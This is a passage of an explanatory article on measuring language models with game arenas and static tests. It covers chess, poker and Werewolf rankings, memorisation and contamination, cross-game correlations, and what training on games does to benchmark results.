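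Only the two Gemini models changed places, and their ratings are too close to tell apart in either competition. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one favourite opening. It could still depend on opening knowledge in general, because the 20 starting points came from the most popular openings on the chess site Lichess, and chess writers have covered all of them at length.

The way the games unfold is better evidence against memorising. By Stockfish's estimates, the models stay roughly level through the opening and separate in the middle game, where most positions are new. A harder test would shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, which would make most opening knowledge useless.

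Using a game as a test doesn't by itself prevent models from relying on memorized material. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested models on six video games, including *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom story with a fixed script. Models whose replies most resembled transcripts posted by fans tended to do better. After the researchers disguised the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason, the link disappeared. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) raises a similar concern about 25 public puzzle games. Two of the models it tested were released after the games, so their near-perfect scores may partly reflect training on them. A shuffled deck gives an arena better protection than a fixed script because it keeps producing new positions.

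### What the same number of replies buys

GPT-5.4's 5,000-hand match against GTO Wizard AI cost $1,915, or about 38 cents a hand, and each hand took nearly eight minutes. If a hand contains two or three decisions, the match took 10,000 to 15,000 replies, roughly as many as the 11,000 that PokerBench needs. PokerBench would measure a model's accuracy to within one or two points, while the match result still had a margin of error of about 7 bb/100 after the luck correction.

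Arenas have drawbacks besides cost. An arena score depends on the harness and the other models in the pool, and a new model can't play one that its maker has switched off. With a static test such as PokerBench, anyone can still compare a new model's result with GPT-4's old score, as long as the questions haven't leaked into the new model's training data.

A match result also reveals little about which decisions a model gets wrong. PokerBench directly shows that Gemma 2B, another small model the researchers trained, was right 73 percent of the time before the flop and only 53 percent after it. Game Arena's chip totals combine the effects of all the decisions, and statistics about playing style don't always separate them. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both raised most of their hands from the small blind (95 and 84 percent), yet Grok 4 won 27 bb/100 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lost 19.

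Reading the models' explanations only partly solves this problem. Dai and colleagues found that language models playing poker often describe a sensible plan and then take an action that doesn't fit it.

### Whether skill at one game means skill at others

Game Arena ran chess, poker and Werewolf with mostly the same models, so comparing its rankings shows how well results in one game predict results in another. The chess column leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, which didn't play poker.

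| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| o3 | 3 | 2 | |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 7 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 10 | 8 |

Gemini 3 Pro led chess and came eighth of ten in poker, while GPT-5.2 led poker and came fourth in chess. The rank correlation between chess and poker is 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, and 0.21 between poker and Werewolf.

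For comparison, Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 for pairs among 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The comparison somewhat favours the benchmarks, because correlations are high in a group that mixes weak and strong models, where the strong ones do better at everything, and Game Arena's models were nearly all recent. With only ten models, the 95% interval for the chess–poker correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. But Gemini 3 Pro's two results are far outside their margins of error, so at least one strong chess player really is a poor poker player under these prompts. An organiser who used only chess to measure strategic reasoning would have picked a model that loses money at poker.

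Researchers have also compared game results with other benchmarks, usually with too few models to support firm conclusions. Kolasani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 between their chess ratings and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with a *p*-value of 0.089, which implies about seven models. *lmgame-Bench* used eight models and found that scores on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, correlate with mathematics and coding scores. Its formula for predicting Sokoban rankings from five groups of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.93, but a good fit was likely because the formula has six adjustable numbers for eight models. Even so, it fits poorly for the number puzzle 2048 (0.25).

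*GENSTRAT* offers better evidence that a broad set of games measures something general. Its researchers built six new games, three of them card games, and had ten models play them. A model's strength on the original 50 games predicted its strength on the new ones better than its standing on Chatbot Arena (LMArena in the paper) did. However, this doesn't show that results from a single game would generalize as well, or that strength at games carries over to other tasks.

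The closest evidence on abilities outside games comes from *CivWorldBench* (2026), in which models forecast events in simulated game worlds. Their scores correlated at 0.73 with their scores on three tests of real-world forecasting. A correlation this strong would appear about 1 percent of the time if the scores were unrelated. However, the models only forecast events and did not play the games.

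### Training on games

If playing games exercises general reasoning, training a model on games should improve its performance on other tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) tested this by training a model through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.2 to 39.6. *Stratagem* (2026) objects that this kind of training may mostly teach rules of thumb, such as "King beats Queen", that are useless outside the game.

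Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, ran controls that help separate the two. They had a large model, Qwen3-32B, play games against itself, trained smaller models on records of its reasoning and moves, and tested them on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and object tracking. The table gives results for the smallest model.

| What Qwen3-4B learned from | Average over 13 benchmarks |
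|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.5% |
| The three *SPIRAL* games | 60.6% |
| 29 families of games, most of them new | 62.5% |
| Ordinary reasoning problems, no games | 60.8% |
| The new games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8% |

Training on game records helps, even though the games contained no school mathematics. But training on ordinary problems produced about 15 of the 17 points of improvement, and removing the written reasoning made the model worse than no training. Most of the gain seems to come from training on a bigger model's written reasoning, whatever the subject. A further stage, in which the small models played against themselves, added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. One model, Mistral-Nemo, gained nothing from the three *SPIRAL* games but 11 points from the ordinary problems. Using a wider variety of games helped, raising the average from 59.1 with four families of games to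 63.5 with 23.

The training also transfers to only some tasks. In *lmgame-Bench*, a model trained on a small version of Sokoban improved from 7.0 to 19.1 on WebShop, a simulated shopping task. Its score on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, stayed at about 89, and its score on BIRD, a test of database queries, fell from 25.0 to 17.5.

Training on the tested game itself has a much larger effect, as seen in the small models that Wang and colleagues trained on eight card games. The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training, and for the best of six commercial models in each game, all playing against simple programs.

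| Game | Before training | After training | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou Dizhu (games won) | 15.5% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
| Guandan (rounds won) | 0% | 66.1% | 2.0% |
| No-limit hold'em (score) | −2.10 | +6.02 | +3.21 |
| UNO (score) | +0.120 | +0.164 | +0.148 |
| Gin Rummy (score) | −0.463 | +0.186 | +0.405 |

A small model overtook much larger ones in most of the games, though not in Gin Rummy. Its gain in UNO was small enough to be due to chance. The trained models also got markedly worse at knowledge questions, mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues recovered part of these abilities with 60,000 general examples and 8,000 game examples, and the models kept most of their skill at cards.

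An arena that included these models would correctly rank them above GPT-4o at Dou Dizhu, because training on the game taught them to play it better, but that ranking would go against the models' general ability. On PokerBench, the trained Llama passed GPT-4 by learning from solved positions much like the questions, which didn't teach it how to answer a donk bet. In both cases, the score is no longer a good sign of broader ability. Secret games would guard against this, and organisers can make them with software, as *GENSTRAT* did when it built its six new games with the engine behind the original 50.

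### Which test for which question

A static test is better for finding out whether a model knows the right action in a given position and which kinds of position it gets wrong. It is also better for following one model through training, when a developer needs a precise answer every few hours and can't wait for 50,000 hands. A static test can also compare models released years apart, if the questions stay secret.

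An arena is better than a static test for finding out which of several models would win, or whether a model can get through a whole game without losing track of it. It is the only option for games that nobody can solve. A fixed opponent such as GTO Wizard AI works better than either for measuring how far a model is from excellent play.

Neither a card-game arena nor a static test can show whether a model would manage a supply chain well. Researchers would have to measure how well models do that job and compare the results with the models' game scores, as *CivWorldBench* did for forecasting.
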